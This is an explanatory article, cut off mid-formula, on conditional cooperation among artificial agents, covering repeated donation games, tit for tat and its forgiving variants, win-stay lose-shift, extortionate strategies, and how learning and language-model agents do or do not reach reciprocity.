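# Conditional cooperation among artificial agents: reciprocity, reputation, memory and communication

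## What is conditional cooperation, and what does trust mean between artificial agents?

Conditional cooperation means helping others only if they have helped you, have helped third parties, or have promised to help. Biologists and economists have long studied it in animals and people. It now matters for software too, because programs have begun to bargain and trade with one another on behalf of different owners.

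Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small experimental market of this sort that the AI company ran among its staff in December 2025. Sixty-nine employees each had an agent, a copy of the language model Claude, with $100 to spend and instructions based on a short interview. The agents posted listings, haggled, and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking their owners for approval. Now suppose two such agents keep trading every week, each selling something to the other. Each can disclose the flaws in its owner's goods or keep quiet about them. Disclosure costs the seller's owner $1 and saves the buyer's owner $3.

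### The dilemma in a single round

The weekly choice facing these two agents is a donation game. Cooperating costs the giver an amount c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent's payoff depends on both moves:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 (b − c) | −1 (−c) |
| **Defect** | 3 (b) | 0 |

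An agent does better by exactly 1 if it defects, whatever the other agent does, because it avoids the cost of cooperating. So an agent that cares only about its own payoff, and expects a single round, defects. Its counterpart reasons the same way, and both get 0 when they could have had 2. Game theorists call a situation a social dilemma when each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Here, mutual cooperation gives each agent b − c more than mutual defection. If c rises until it equals b, that gain disappears, and no strategy can make cooperating a best reply, however long its memory. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) sets out this limit.

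Recent language models mostly behave as this reasoning predicts in a single round. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six language-model agents to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Five defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

### Repetition and tit for tat

Repeating the game changes the agents' incentives, because an agent's move in one round can affect what the other does in later rounds. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability δ, called the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.8 means five rounds on average. Uncertainty about the end matters because if both agents knew which round was the last, they would defect in it, which would leave them no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to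 the first.

The best-known rule for such a game is tit for tat: cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move. (It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.) Two agents that both follow it cooperate throughout, and each expects 2 per round, or 2/(1 − δ) in total. If one of them switches to permanent defection, it collects 3 in the first round and 0 ever after, since the other copies its defection. The switch does not pay as long as

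2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means δ ≥ 1/3.

With letters in place of numbers, (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b gives δ ≥ c/b.

A player could also defect once against tit for tat and then return to cooperating. It gains 1 in the round when it defects. In the next round, if there is one, tit for tat defects while the player cooperates, so the player gets −1 instead of 2, a loss of 3. Defecting once is therefore worthwhile if 3δ is less than 1, which is the same threshold as before. In general, each act of cooperation with tit for tat gives up c in the current round and gains b in the next, if there is one.

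The threshold of one third is low largely because of the benefit and cost chosen. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, point out that many real opportunities for cooperation have a benefit-to-cost ratio between one and two, which puts the threshold between 1/2 and 1. The threshold is also higher in small populations if success means earning more than one's neighbours. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (2023) gives a formula for the lowest continuation probability at which a group of reciprocators can out-earn a single defector among them. For b = 3 and c = 1, this probability is about 0.43 in a population of ten, and it falls towards 1/3 as the population grows.

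### The folk theorem and its limit

Tit for tat is one of many rules that can sustain cooperation. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. The folk theorem of repeated games is, roughly, that almost any feasible division of payoffs can be an equilibrium if the players value future payoffs enough and each receives more than it could secure against hostile opponents. The players also need enough information about past moves to respond to them, a requirement that *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) stresses.

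Tewolde and colleagues prove a version that is easier to picture. If every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the one-round game, repetition can sustain that outcome when δ is high enough. Players follow the agreed path until somebody leaves it, then play the one-round equilibrium forever. In the donation game, that means cooperating until the first defection and defecting from then on.

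But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, at every δ. If the other agent always defects, an agent that cooperates loses 1 a round and gets nothing in return, so its best reply is to defect too. Even at δ = 0.99, two agents can be stuck defecting, each earning 2 less per round than if both cooperated, and neither can get out alone. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium a population will reach. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) starts from this gap.

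### Groups

Many dilemmas involve more than two agents. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a common pot, which is multiplied by some factor and split equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. The payoffs in Tewolde and colleagues' three-player version match a game in which each player starts with 1 unit and the factor is 1.5. Each contributed unit returns 0.5 to every player, so a player loses half a unit by contributing, whatever the others do. Yet all three finish with 1.5 if everyone contributes and with 1 if nobody does. A lone free-rider finishes with 2. A contributor can retaliate only by ceasing to contribute, which takes half a unit from the other contributor as well as from the free-rider.

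### Learners and language-model agents

Tit for tat is a fixed rule written by a programmer, whereas a learner works out its rule from experience. The learner's current rule is called its policy, and it gives the chance of each action in each situation the learner can observe. After acting, the learner receives a reward, a number for how well things went, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the reward. Many learners do this by gradient updates. They estimate which small change to the numbers in the policy would raise the expected reward fastest, take a step in that direction, and repeat. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

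A policy in Wolfe and Plotkin's model has two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. Tit for tat is (1, 0) and permanent defection is (0, 0). A learner becomes more cooperative when its *partner's* first probability exceeds the second by more than c/b, the same ratio as before. For example, if b = 3, c = 1 and the partner's policy is (0.9, 0.2), the learner gives up 1 by cooperating once more and gets back 3 × 0.7 = 2.1, so the update raises both of the learner's probabilities. If the partner's probabilities differ by only 0.2, the learner gets back 0.6 and the update lowers both.

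Policies are usually far bigger than this. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks in small simulated worlds that have no single "cooperate" action. In one, an agent earns reward by eating apples, but apples grow only if waste is cleared from a river, so cooperating means leaving the apples to clear it. The agent has to learn both how to cooperate and whether to. The simplest learner in such a world is an independent learner, which learns to increase its own reward and treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment, an assumption that is false whenever they are learning too.

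A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose its moves and write its messages. It is already trained when the game begins, and it reads the rules in ordinary language. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, each agent's instructions included the results of the last three rounds. The agent could adapt only by reading these results, because there were no gradient updates between rounds. Language-model agents are convenient to study because the same agent can enter any game that someone can describe, whereas researchers have to build a reinforcement learner for the game at hand. But prior training also makes the results harder to interpret. Tewolde and colleagues found that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect that the game may be easy or over-represented in the models' training text.

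### Trust without goodwill

An artificial agent trusts another when it is ready to cooperate, or to stop checking, because it expects the other to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates is not trusting anyone, since it would treat a known cheat in the same way. Nor is an agent that predicts cooperation but still inspects every delivery, because it is not relying on its prediction.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* that game theorists have tended to equate trust with cooperative moves, when trust is only one cause of those moves. Psychological definitions of trust refer to inner states, which nobody can yet measure in a language model in an interpretable way. Perret and colleagues instead propose measuring trust by how often an agent gives up some of its payoff to check on its partner.

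Checking an agent's work takes effort when its owner can't easily see how well it did. In Anthropic's market, a broken folding bike fetched $65 when the larger Claude model sold it and $38 when the smaller one did, with the same buyer and seller. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

The trusting strategy that Perret and colleagues study starts as tit for tat, checking its partner's move every round. Once the partner has cooperated a set number of times more than it has defected, the strategy cooperates and checks only occasionally, with a probability of 0.25 per round in their main runs. If it catches a defection, it returns to tit for tat permanently. They tested it against an exploiter that cooperates until the trusting strategy stops checking every round, then defects permanently. Checking reduces a player's payoff,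 and in their simulated populations, adding both strategies raised cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma at every size of reduction they tried.

That is encouraging, though the exploiter is crude. Under the same rule, with b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that defects once after winning trust and then cooperates saves 1. With probability 0.25, its partner notices and withholds 3 in the next round, so the expected loss is at most 0.75. The agent therefore gains by defecting, however long the relationship is likely to last. To deter it, the probability of a check times δb must be at least c, which at δ = 0.8 means checking in about 42 percent of rounds. Perret and colleagues did not include such an agent among their five strategies.

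Many philosophers would not call any of this trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* sets out the usual objection that trust is more than reliance. People rely on an alarm clock and are disappointed when it fails, but it cannot betray them. The philosopher Annette Baier argued that the difference is goodwill, because when we trust others we count on them to act out of care for us. Her critics answer that we trust strangers without presuming any goodwill, and that a confidence trickster can count on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Russell Hardin's account is closer to game theory. He holds that a trustworthy party looks after your interests because it wants the relationship to continue. This is very nearly the reasoning behind δ ≥ c/b, and Hardin's opponents object that it describes mere reliability. They may well be right about friendship, but whether two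 trading programs will keep disclosing flaws is only a question of reliability, and answering it does not require claiming that software bears anyone goodwill.

Agents don't need to trust each other when enforcement guarantees cooperation. Suppose the two trading agents sign a binding contract under which whoever defects pays the other 2. Defecting then saves an agent 1 but requires it to pay 2, so each cooperates even in a single round, and even if it expects the other to defect. The agents still need to trust whoever enforces the contract.

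### Three questions for the evidence

**Does a cooperative equilibrium exist?** We can answer this for a given game with algebra, as we did for tit for tat at δ ≥ 1/3. The algebra shows only whether one agent would gain by stopping when all of them are already cooperating.

**Do learners reach cooperation?** Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners in a donation game where the recipient gained twice what the donor gave up. All the learners started from random policies. When they all had the same learning rate, the population ended in permanent defection. When learning rates varied among learners, the population settled close to a forgiving form of tit for tat, with payoffs near the best possible. The game and its equilibria were the same in both cases, so we could not have predicted which population would cooperate from a proof that cooperation can be stable.

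Conditional cooperation has to cope with agents that defect by mistake, strangers with no history, and partners who leave. When Eccles and colleagues removed the reciprocating partners and continued training, the agents that had learned to cooperate alongside them gradually returned to free-riding. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, language models captured on average 59 percent of the available gains from cooperation when they kept the same co-players. They captured at most 32 percent when their co-players changed every round, even though each model could look up what its new partner had done before.

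## Why is tit for tat not enough, even between two players?

Tit for tat owes its reputation to Axelrod's two computer tournaments. He invited academics and members of the public to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, of which the donation game is a special case. In each round, two cooperators scored 3 points each and two defectors scored 1 each. If only one player defected, it scored 5 and the other scored 0. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself, and one that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Tit for tat won both tournaments, the first with 14 entries and the second with 63.

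Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent within a match, because it defects only in reply to a defection. It won because its matches tended to leave both sides with high scores. Axelrod attributed this to five properties: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it returns to cooperation when the other player does, it doesn't try to beat its opponent, and it is simple.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63 percent of the repetitions. A program by Otto Borufsen, which originally came third, won 31 percent, so Axelrod could easily have had a different winner. Borufsen's program mostly played tit for tat, but had routines for breaking out of runs of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves it also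 checked whether its opponent looked random or hostile, and defected if so.

The other entries also suited tit for tat. Entrants in the second tournament knew that tit for tat had won the first, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. The average program cooperated in 75 percent of its moves. With one to four extra programs added, tit for tat still won between 61 and 85 percent of the time. But when Knight and colleagues added 209 newer programs, it finished outside the top 16. Most of the leaders were rules tuned by automated search, and they cooperated with one another while exploiting weaker programs. The results therefore supported the advice to retaliate and forgive, but not the advice to be simple and avoid envy. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, tested 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments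 and found none that did well across the whole range of settings.

Axelrod's players also never made mistakes. When Knight and colleagues flipped 1 percent of moves at random in the original field, average cooperation fell to 65 percent and tit for tat dropped out of the top ten. They concede this is a little unfair, because many entrants would have written more forgiving programs if they had known. But mistakes hurt tit for tat outside that field too, even when it plays itself.

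### What one mistake does

Suppose the two trading agents, A and B, both play tit for tat, and A accidentally fails to mention a flaw. The next week, B retaliates while A cooperates again. The week after, A retaliates and B cooperates. They keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake.

The second slip is as likely to leave both agents defecting as to leave both cooperating. Whichever it is, the slip after that starts the alternation again. Over a long relationship the agents spend half their time alternating, a quarter cooperating together and a quarter defecting together, which means equal time in each of the four outcomes. With b = 3 and c = 1, each agent averages

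(2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1

per round instead of 2. Two agents that tossed coins would do as well.

This result doesn't depend on the error rate, which determines only how quickly the agents reach it. If each move has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, agents with a continuation probability of 0.8 still average 1.91 per round, because most of their relationships end before any move goes wrong. At a continuation probability of 0.99, they average 1.33. So errors do the most damage in long relationships, where cooperation is otherwise easiest to sustain.

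### How much to forgive

One fix is to forgive some defections, but if an agent forgives too many, its partner does better by defecting.

Game theorists call a rule reactive if it depends only on the other player's last move, like the policies in Wolfe and Plotkin's model. Against a co-player that cooperates with probability p after you cooperated and q after you defected, the threshold is the one their learners faced: in a long relationship, cooperating pays exactly when

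p − q > c/b.

We can also write this in terms of averages. If you cooperate in a fraction x of rounds, your average payoff is

bq + x[b(p − q) − c].

You do best by always cooperating when the bracket is positive and never cooperating when it is negative. When it is zero, you get bq whatever you do.

Generous tit for tat sets p = 1, so it always repays cooperation, and it forgives a defection with probability q. Cooperating remains the best reply as long as q is at most 1 − c/b, which is 2/3 in the running example. A shorter relationship lowers this limit, because the co-player's reply comes only if there is another round. The limit then becomes 1 − c/(δb), which is about 0.58 at δ = 0.8.

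A little forgiveness provides most of the benefit. With 1 percent errors, two agents in a long relationship average 1.83 per round if they forgive a tenth of defections, 1.94 if they forgive a third and 1.97 if they forgive two thirds. Over the same range, the amount that a constant defector can take from such an agent rises from 0.3 per round to 1 and then to 2, which is as much as a cooperator gets. Setting q close to its limit therefore adds very little protection against accidents and lets constant defectors take much more.

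Forgiveness can help even without errors. Knight and colleagues added the entrants from a later tournament to Axelrod's field, and a version of generous tit for tat that forgave a third of defections finished third, just ahead of tit for tat.

In a population of forgiving agents, one that forgives a little more than its neighbours does at least as well as they do while everyone is cooperating, so nothing stops the average q from rising past 1 − c/b. Constant defectors then prosper. In the simulations of *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, cooperation typically collapsed because reciprocators became too lenient.

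### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift repairs mistakes differently. The agent repeats its last move if that earned one of the two higher payoffs (3 or 2) and switches if it earned one of the lower two (0 or −1). It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Unlike tit for tat, which depends only on the other player's last move, win-stay, lose-shift also depends on the agent's own. Both are memory-one strategies, which set the chance of cooperating based only on the outcome of the last round.

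Suppose again that A defects by accident while B cooperates. A earned 3, so it repeats its defection. B earned −1, so it switches to defection. Now both earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation two rounds after the slip. With an error rate of 1 percent, two such agents average 1.94 per round, the same as two agents that forgive a third of defections.

Unlike the generous strategy, win-stay, lose-shift also exploits agents that cooperate unconditionally. Once it defects by mistake against such an agent and earns 3, it keeps defecting until another slip occurs. If slips are rare, it averages 2.5 over a long relationship, while the unconditional cooperator averages 0.5. Excessive leniency therefore can't spread through a population of win-stay, lose-shift players without lowering the lenient agents' payoffs. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993) reported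 that the strategy was unexpectedly successful in simulations where mutation and selection acted on a varied population of probabilistic strategies.

But it copes badly with an agent that always defects. It cooperates, loses, switches to defection, gets 0, and switches back, so it cooperates in every other round. The defector collects b/2 on average. Two players of win-stay, lose-shift earn b − c from each other, so a defector among them does worse than they do only if

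b − c > b/2, which means b > 2c.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared win-stay, lose-shift with a few well-known rivals and found the same condition, b > 2c. When it holds, any player who switches to another strategy while everyone else keeps to win-stay, lose-shift does strictly worse. Our running example meets this condition, and the players earn 2 while the defector earns 1.5. If b is only 1.5, however, the players earn 0.5 and the defector 0.75. That's a serious limitation if Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak are right that many real opportunities for cooperation have a benefit-to-cost ratio between one and two. Win-stay, lose-shift also needs a longer relationship than tit for tat does. The continuation probability must be at least c/(b − c), which is 1/2 in the running example, while tit for tat needs only 1/3.

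### Extortion

So far, both players have earned equal payoffs whenever cooperation succeeded. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that one player can choose a fixed rule that gives it most of the gains and still makes full cooperation the other player's best reply.

A reactive rule is enough to see how. Let an extortioner cooperate with probability 0.6 after its co-player cooperated and never after a defection. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in 0.6x of them. Over a long game their average payoffs are

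- extortioner: 3x − 0.6x = 2.4x
- co-player: 3(0.6x) − x = 0.8x

The extortioner gets three times as much as the co-player, whatever x is and however the co-player times its moves. The co-player can raise its own payoff only by cooperating more, which raises the extortioner's payoff by three times as much. Its best reply is to always cooperate, which gives it 0.8. The extortioner then gets 2.4, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

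Press and Dyson's general result is that certain memory-one strategies force the two average payoffs onto a straight line,

αs<sub>X</sub> + βs<sub>Y</sub> + γ = 0,

where s<sub>X</sub> and s<sub>Y</sub> are the players' averages and player X alone chooses the constants α, β and γ, within limits. They call these zero-determinant strategies, after a determinant that vanishes in the proof. An extortioner uses the line

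s<sub>X</sub> − P = χ(s<sub>Y</sub> − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. In the example above, P is 0 and χ is 3. Setting χ to 1 gives tit for tat, which holds the two payoffs equal. Other choices let X fix Y's average anywhere between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. We have already met one such case, the reactive rule with p − q = c/b. X can't fix its own average in the same way. Nor does it help Y to remember more rounds than X does.

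An opponent that only tries to improve its own score can be extorted this way. Press and Dyson simulated one that adjusted its strategy in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5, using Axelrod's payoffs. In all ten runs, it ended up with about 1.59 points per round while the extortioner had 3.94. An opponent that understands the extortion can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both scores, in the hope of better terms. But this is futile if the extortioner's rule can't change. The human subjects in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* often gave in. When the games were long enough and the subjects knew they were facing a program, the extortionate program scored higher than a generous one, and by the end over half of the extortioners averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them.

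The main reply to Press and Dyson is that as extortioners succeed, they meet each other more often. Two copies of the rule above each cooperate at 0.6 times the other's rate, so cooperation between them dies out and both earn 0. Extortioners can coexist with unconditional cooperators. With our payoffs, the formula in Hilbe and colleagues gives a stable mixture of one third extortioners and two thirds cooperators, but tit for tat, constant defection and win-stay, lose-shift can each invade it. When Hilbe and colleagues allowed all memory-one strategies to evolve, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer, where earning more than a neighbour matters more than earning a lot. In larger populations, extortioners mainly helped break up groups of defectors, which allowed win-stay, lose-shift to spread.

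That reply assumes that everyone belongs to one population. Hilbe and colleagues also simulated hosts playing against faster-evolving symbionts. Extortioners never met each other in this setup, and the slower-evolving hosts came to take more than 90 percent of the gains. They point out that buyers and sellers are also separate populations. A seller's agent with a fixed extortionate rule might therefore do well for a long time in a market where the buyers' agents keep adapting.

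### Partners and rivals

Most of the strategies in this section are either partners or rivals. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) defines a partner strategy as one that is never the first to defect and against which full cooperation is a best reply. Tit for tat is a partner when δ is at least c/b, generous tit for tat when its generosity stays within its limit, and win-stay, lose-shift when b and δ are high enough. A rival strategy never earns less than its co-player, whatever the co-player does. Constant defection and extortioners that open with a defection are rivals. Unconditional cooperation is neither a partner nor a rival, since it gives its co-player no reason to cooperate and earns less than any co-player who defects.

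No strategy can be both if the game might end after any round. A partner has to cooperate in the first round, and if the other player defects then and ever after, the partner has lost c and can never catch up. To rule out that loss, a rival must never be the first to cooperate. Two rivals therefore defect forever, each successfully avoiding being beaten and each earning 0. (In an endless game without errors the first round stops mattering, and tit for tat qualifies as both. Some strategies with longer memories, the "friendly rivals" of *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, combine the two as well.)

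A designer who judges agents by whether they beat their opponents will thus select rivals, and a population of rivals does as badly as possible. Evolution can also favour rivals when populations are small. In *Simple evolution*, payoffs remained low in many prisoner's dilemmas when populations had 100 members and new strategies rarely appeared. In populations of 1,000 whose members tried a random new strategy one time in a hundred, memory-one strategies reached the maximum payoff in every prisoner's dilemma in the study. The variety of strategies in these larger populations slowed the drift towards leniency, so cooperation lasted longer once it started.

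### Taking turns

All the calculations above assume that both players move at once, but real agents often act in turn. For example, one may disclose a flaw on Monday and the other on Thursday. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026) observe in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N* that the standard game can be a poor model of dealings between a donor and a recipient.

Taking turns hardly affects which strategies are equilibria. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025) lists the conditions for a memory-one strategy to be a partner when players take turns in an endless, error-free game. Generous tit for tat can still forgive a defection with probability at most 1 − c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift still requires b to be at least 2c.

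Recovery from errors is another matter. If A slips, tit for tat has B copy the defection, A copy B's, and so on, so both defect until the next slip. Win-stay, lose-shift no longer repairs the damage either. B sees that its own last move and A's differ, so it defects. A now sees two defections and cooperates. But B's last move was a defection, so the moves differ again and B defects again. The agents settle into two defections followed by one act of cooperation, over and over, until another slip happens to release them. With b = 3, c = 1 and 1 percent errors, the average payoffs per round in a long relationship are:

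| | Both move at once | Players take turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 1 | 1 |
| **Generous tit for tat (forgives a third)** | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1.94 | 1 |

Taking turns doesn't affect generous tit for tat, because each agent has a chance to forgive at every move, and once one does, the other follows. Win-stay, lose-shift relies on both agents defecting in the same round and then switching together, which they can't do when they take turns.

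Sun and colleagues also studied games in which the players' moves change the environment. In their model, cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2 in a rich environment or 1.5 in a poor one, and defections tend to make the environment poor. In simulated populations of 50, players who took turns moving cooperated 48 percent of the time when the environment could change, compared with 28 percent when it was always rich and 13 percent when it was always poor. A defector in the changing environment risks retaliation, and even if its partner keeps cooperating, that cooperation is worth less. If the benefit falls by more than the cost of cooperating, that loss alone is enough to deter defection.

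Earlier work in fixed environments had found similar levels of cooperation whether players took turns or moved simultaneously. In changing environments, Sun and colleagues found less cooperation in most cases when players took turns. The exception was when a defection on the latest move always left the environment poor and cooperating afterwards only sometimes restored it. They attribute the general result partly to uncertainty and mistrust, which seems hard to reconcile with simulated players that are just lists of probabilities. They also argue, more convincingly, that taking turns lets a defector leave its partner to bear more of the environmental damage.

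## Do learning agents reach reciprocity on their own, and can it be designed in?

Programmers wrote tit for tat and competing strategies by hand. A learning agent has to discover such a strategy while its partner is also learning, and two independent learners usually end up defecting against each other.

Suppose trading agent A happens to start out cooperating with probability 0.9 after B cooperates and 0.2 after B defects, while B cooperates half the time whatever A does. A reciprocates enough that B does better by cooperating, so B's next update makes it more cooperative. A's update makes it less cooperative, because B's moves don't depend on A's and A gets nothing back for cooperating. After these updates, each agent faces a partner that behaves differently from the one it adjusted to. If A stops reciprocating before B starts, neither agent gains by cooperating.

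Most partners that a new learner could meet reciprocate too little, as B does. If a partner draws its two probabilities at random, the first exceeds the second by at least the required c/b with probability (1 − c/b)²/2. This is 2 in 9 in the running example and 1 in 8 if b is twice c.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether pairs of learners would reach reciprocity on their own, under conditions that should have helped them. Each learner could set its chance of cooperating after each of the four outcomes of the last round, so it could have learned tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift. Games began as if both players had just cooperated, and lasted 20 rounds on average. The pairs still cooperated reliably only when the reward for defecting was so low that cooperating was the better move even in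 a single round. People in laboratory experiments do come to cooperate in games with similar payoffs and lengths.

Simulated evolution also does better, because a tit for tat player that appears by mutation among defectors loses one round to each of them but gains over many rounds whenever it meets another tit for tat player. A learner with a single partner can't benefit in this way. It has nobody else to meet, and it changes its policy in small steps, each of which has to increase its reward against that partner's current behavior.

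### Populations that learn to cooperate

A large population can escape this trap if its members learn at different speeds. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations, every learner played a long repeated game against every other, then all of them made a gradient update at the same time, based on their average payoffs. The simulations kept every probability of cooperating between 0.001 and 0.999 to represent occasional mistakes. The learning rate was either 0.2 for everyone or varied between learners from 0.01 to 0.39.

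At first everyone becomes less cooperative. The fast learners are soon defecting all the time, while a slow learner that started with a high chance of returning cooperation keeps most of that chance. From then on it mostly meets defection, so its payoff depends heavily on whether it forgives defections and hardly at all on how it responds to cooperation. If everyone else always defected, its forgiveness would fall 999 times as fast as its readiness to return cooperation. It ends up playing something close to tit for tat. Once there are enough of these players, cooperating earns more than defecting, first for them and later for the fast learners, and the whole population moves to tit for tat and then to its generous version.

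When all agents learn at the same speed, none stays reciprocal enough for cooperation to start rising. Wolfe and Plotkin tested this by swapping the learning rates when forgiveness had disappeared. A population that had learned at varied speeds until then still reached cooperation after they gave every agent the same low rate, while a population that had learned at a uniform speed still ended in defection after they varied its rates.

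Varied learning rates also helped populations recover from shocks. When everyone forgives as much as the generous limit allows, all strategies earn the same, so no learner has a reason to stay where it is. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 500 trials for each kind of population, nudging a random share of 250 cooperating learners away from this point. Populations with varied rates always returned to a state where learners almost always repaid cooperation, while those with uniform rates never did.

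Some benefit-to-cost ratios were too low for cooperation however much the learning rates varied, and populations of only ten gave mixed results. The learners' task was also unusually easy because each knew exactly which small change would raise its payoff against the whole population, whereas a real learner would have to estimate this from a limited number of games. Their strategies depended only on the partner's last move, which excludes win-stay, lose-shift and many extortionate strategies. Wolfe and Plotkin acknowledge that including these strategies might change the outcome.

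Randomness can replace varied learning rates. When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to every update, a population with uniform rates also reached something like generous tit for tat. They cite a similar result by Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), who found that random fluctuations in reinforcement learning raised cooperation among agents with memory-one strategies. But even with randomness, 98.9 percent of 1,000 isolated pairs fell below 5 percent cooperation, and the rest stayed near full cooperation. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2022) found the same difference between pairs and populations without varied learning rates. In their model, two learners typically failed, while a large population could succeed if its members met at random and rarely saw the same partner again.

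Simple, selfish learners can learn to cooperate, but in these models they need a large population and something that sustains reciprocity while most of that population is defecting. Two trading agents that deal mainly with each other have neither. One remedy is to have each learner anticipate how its partner will learn, and another is to build reciprocity into the agents.

### Games without a "cooperate" move

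A programmer can build in reciprocity with one line of code when each player chooses between two labelled moves. This is much harder in games where cooperating and defecting are whole courses of action that an agent has to learn, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) named sequential social dilemmas.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's game Coins, two players move around a 5-by-5 board on which coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Leaving such a coin alone therefore means giving up 1 point to spare the other player a loss of 2. Agents trained only on their own points learned to grab every coin and averaged 2 points per game. Agents trained on the sum of both players' points learned to take only their own coins and averaged 68.

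These agents saw only the current board, which doesn't show who took which coin earlier. An agent with no other information can't reciprocate. Memory makes reciprocity possible, but mutual defection remains an equilibrium, so training may still end there. Between 2017 and 2020, several researchers tried to prevent this by deciding in advance what the agent should remember and how it should respond.

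### Comparing moves with a cooperative policy

Lerer and Peysakhovich called their design approximate Markov tit for tat. (A Markov game is one in which the current state and the players' actions determine the chances of what happens next.) The agent first trains two policies by playing against copies of itself, a selfish one that maximises its own reward and a cooperative one that maximises the sum of both players' rewards. It then plays as follows:

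1. It starts with the cooperative policy and compares each of its partner's moves with the move that this policy would have made.
2. If the moves differ, it simulates the rest of the game many times from each. The difference in the partner's average reward is what the partner gained by deviating.
3. It keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a set threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for just long enough to cost the partner more than it gained.
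4. It then wipes the record and goes back to cooperating.

A partner that defects in the donation game gains 1 but loses 2 for each round of mutual cooperation it misses, so one round of punishment is enough to deter defection. The partner doesn't have to cooperate during that round to be forgiven, which makes the design closer to win-stay, lose-shift than to tit for tat.

Lerer and Peysakhovich ran 1,000 games of Coins for each pairing. The average points for the strategy on the left were:

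| | Against cooperative policy | Against selfish policy | Against approximate Markov tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative policy** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Selfish policy** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **Approximate Markov tit for tat** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

A partner of the reciprocator earns 65 by cooperating and 32 by being selfish, while a partner of an unconditional cooperator does better by being selfish. The reciprocator also loses much less to a selfish partner than the unconditional cooperator does, but it still loses something because it gives the partner another chance after every punishment. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment heavier than the last.

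They then trained a new selfish learner against a fixed reciprocator. It learned to cooperate, and both agents earned more than a pair of selfish agents would have. This result matters more than the table because the learner was free to search for ways to cheat and apparently found none worth using.

Judging moves by their consequences was essential. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that turned selfish for good as soon as its partner made any move that its own cooperative policy wouldn't have made. Two such agents averaged 2 points, as little as two selfish ones. There is often more than one good route to a coin, and this agent turned selfish even when its partner had harmlessly taken a different one.

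The evidence from their other game is weaker. They changed the video game Pong so that a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2. Two cooperators therefore just pass the ball back and forth. According to their summary, the reciprocator's partner gains 2.5 points by cooperating instead of being selfish, but in their full results the partner gets −4 in both cases, which would mean it gains nothing.

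The design also needs a lot of information, because the agent has to be able to simulate the game, see its partner's moves, and know what the partner gains from them. The design also defines cooperation as whatever gives the highest total reward, which doesn't always settle who should do what. Eccles and colleagues give the example of their river game, where the total is highest if some agents clean the river while others eat the apples, but the definition doesn't determine which agents should clean.

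### Watching only one's own rewards

An agent that can't see its partner's moves can still notice how well it is doing itself. In Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, the same two researchers built an agent that cooperates as long as its own average reward is high enough. The threshold is

T = (1 − α)ρ<sub>CC</sub> + αρ<sub>CD</sub>,

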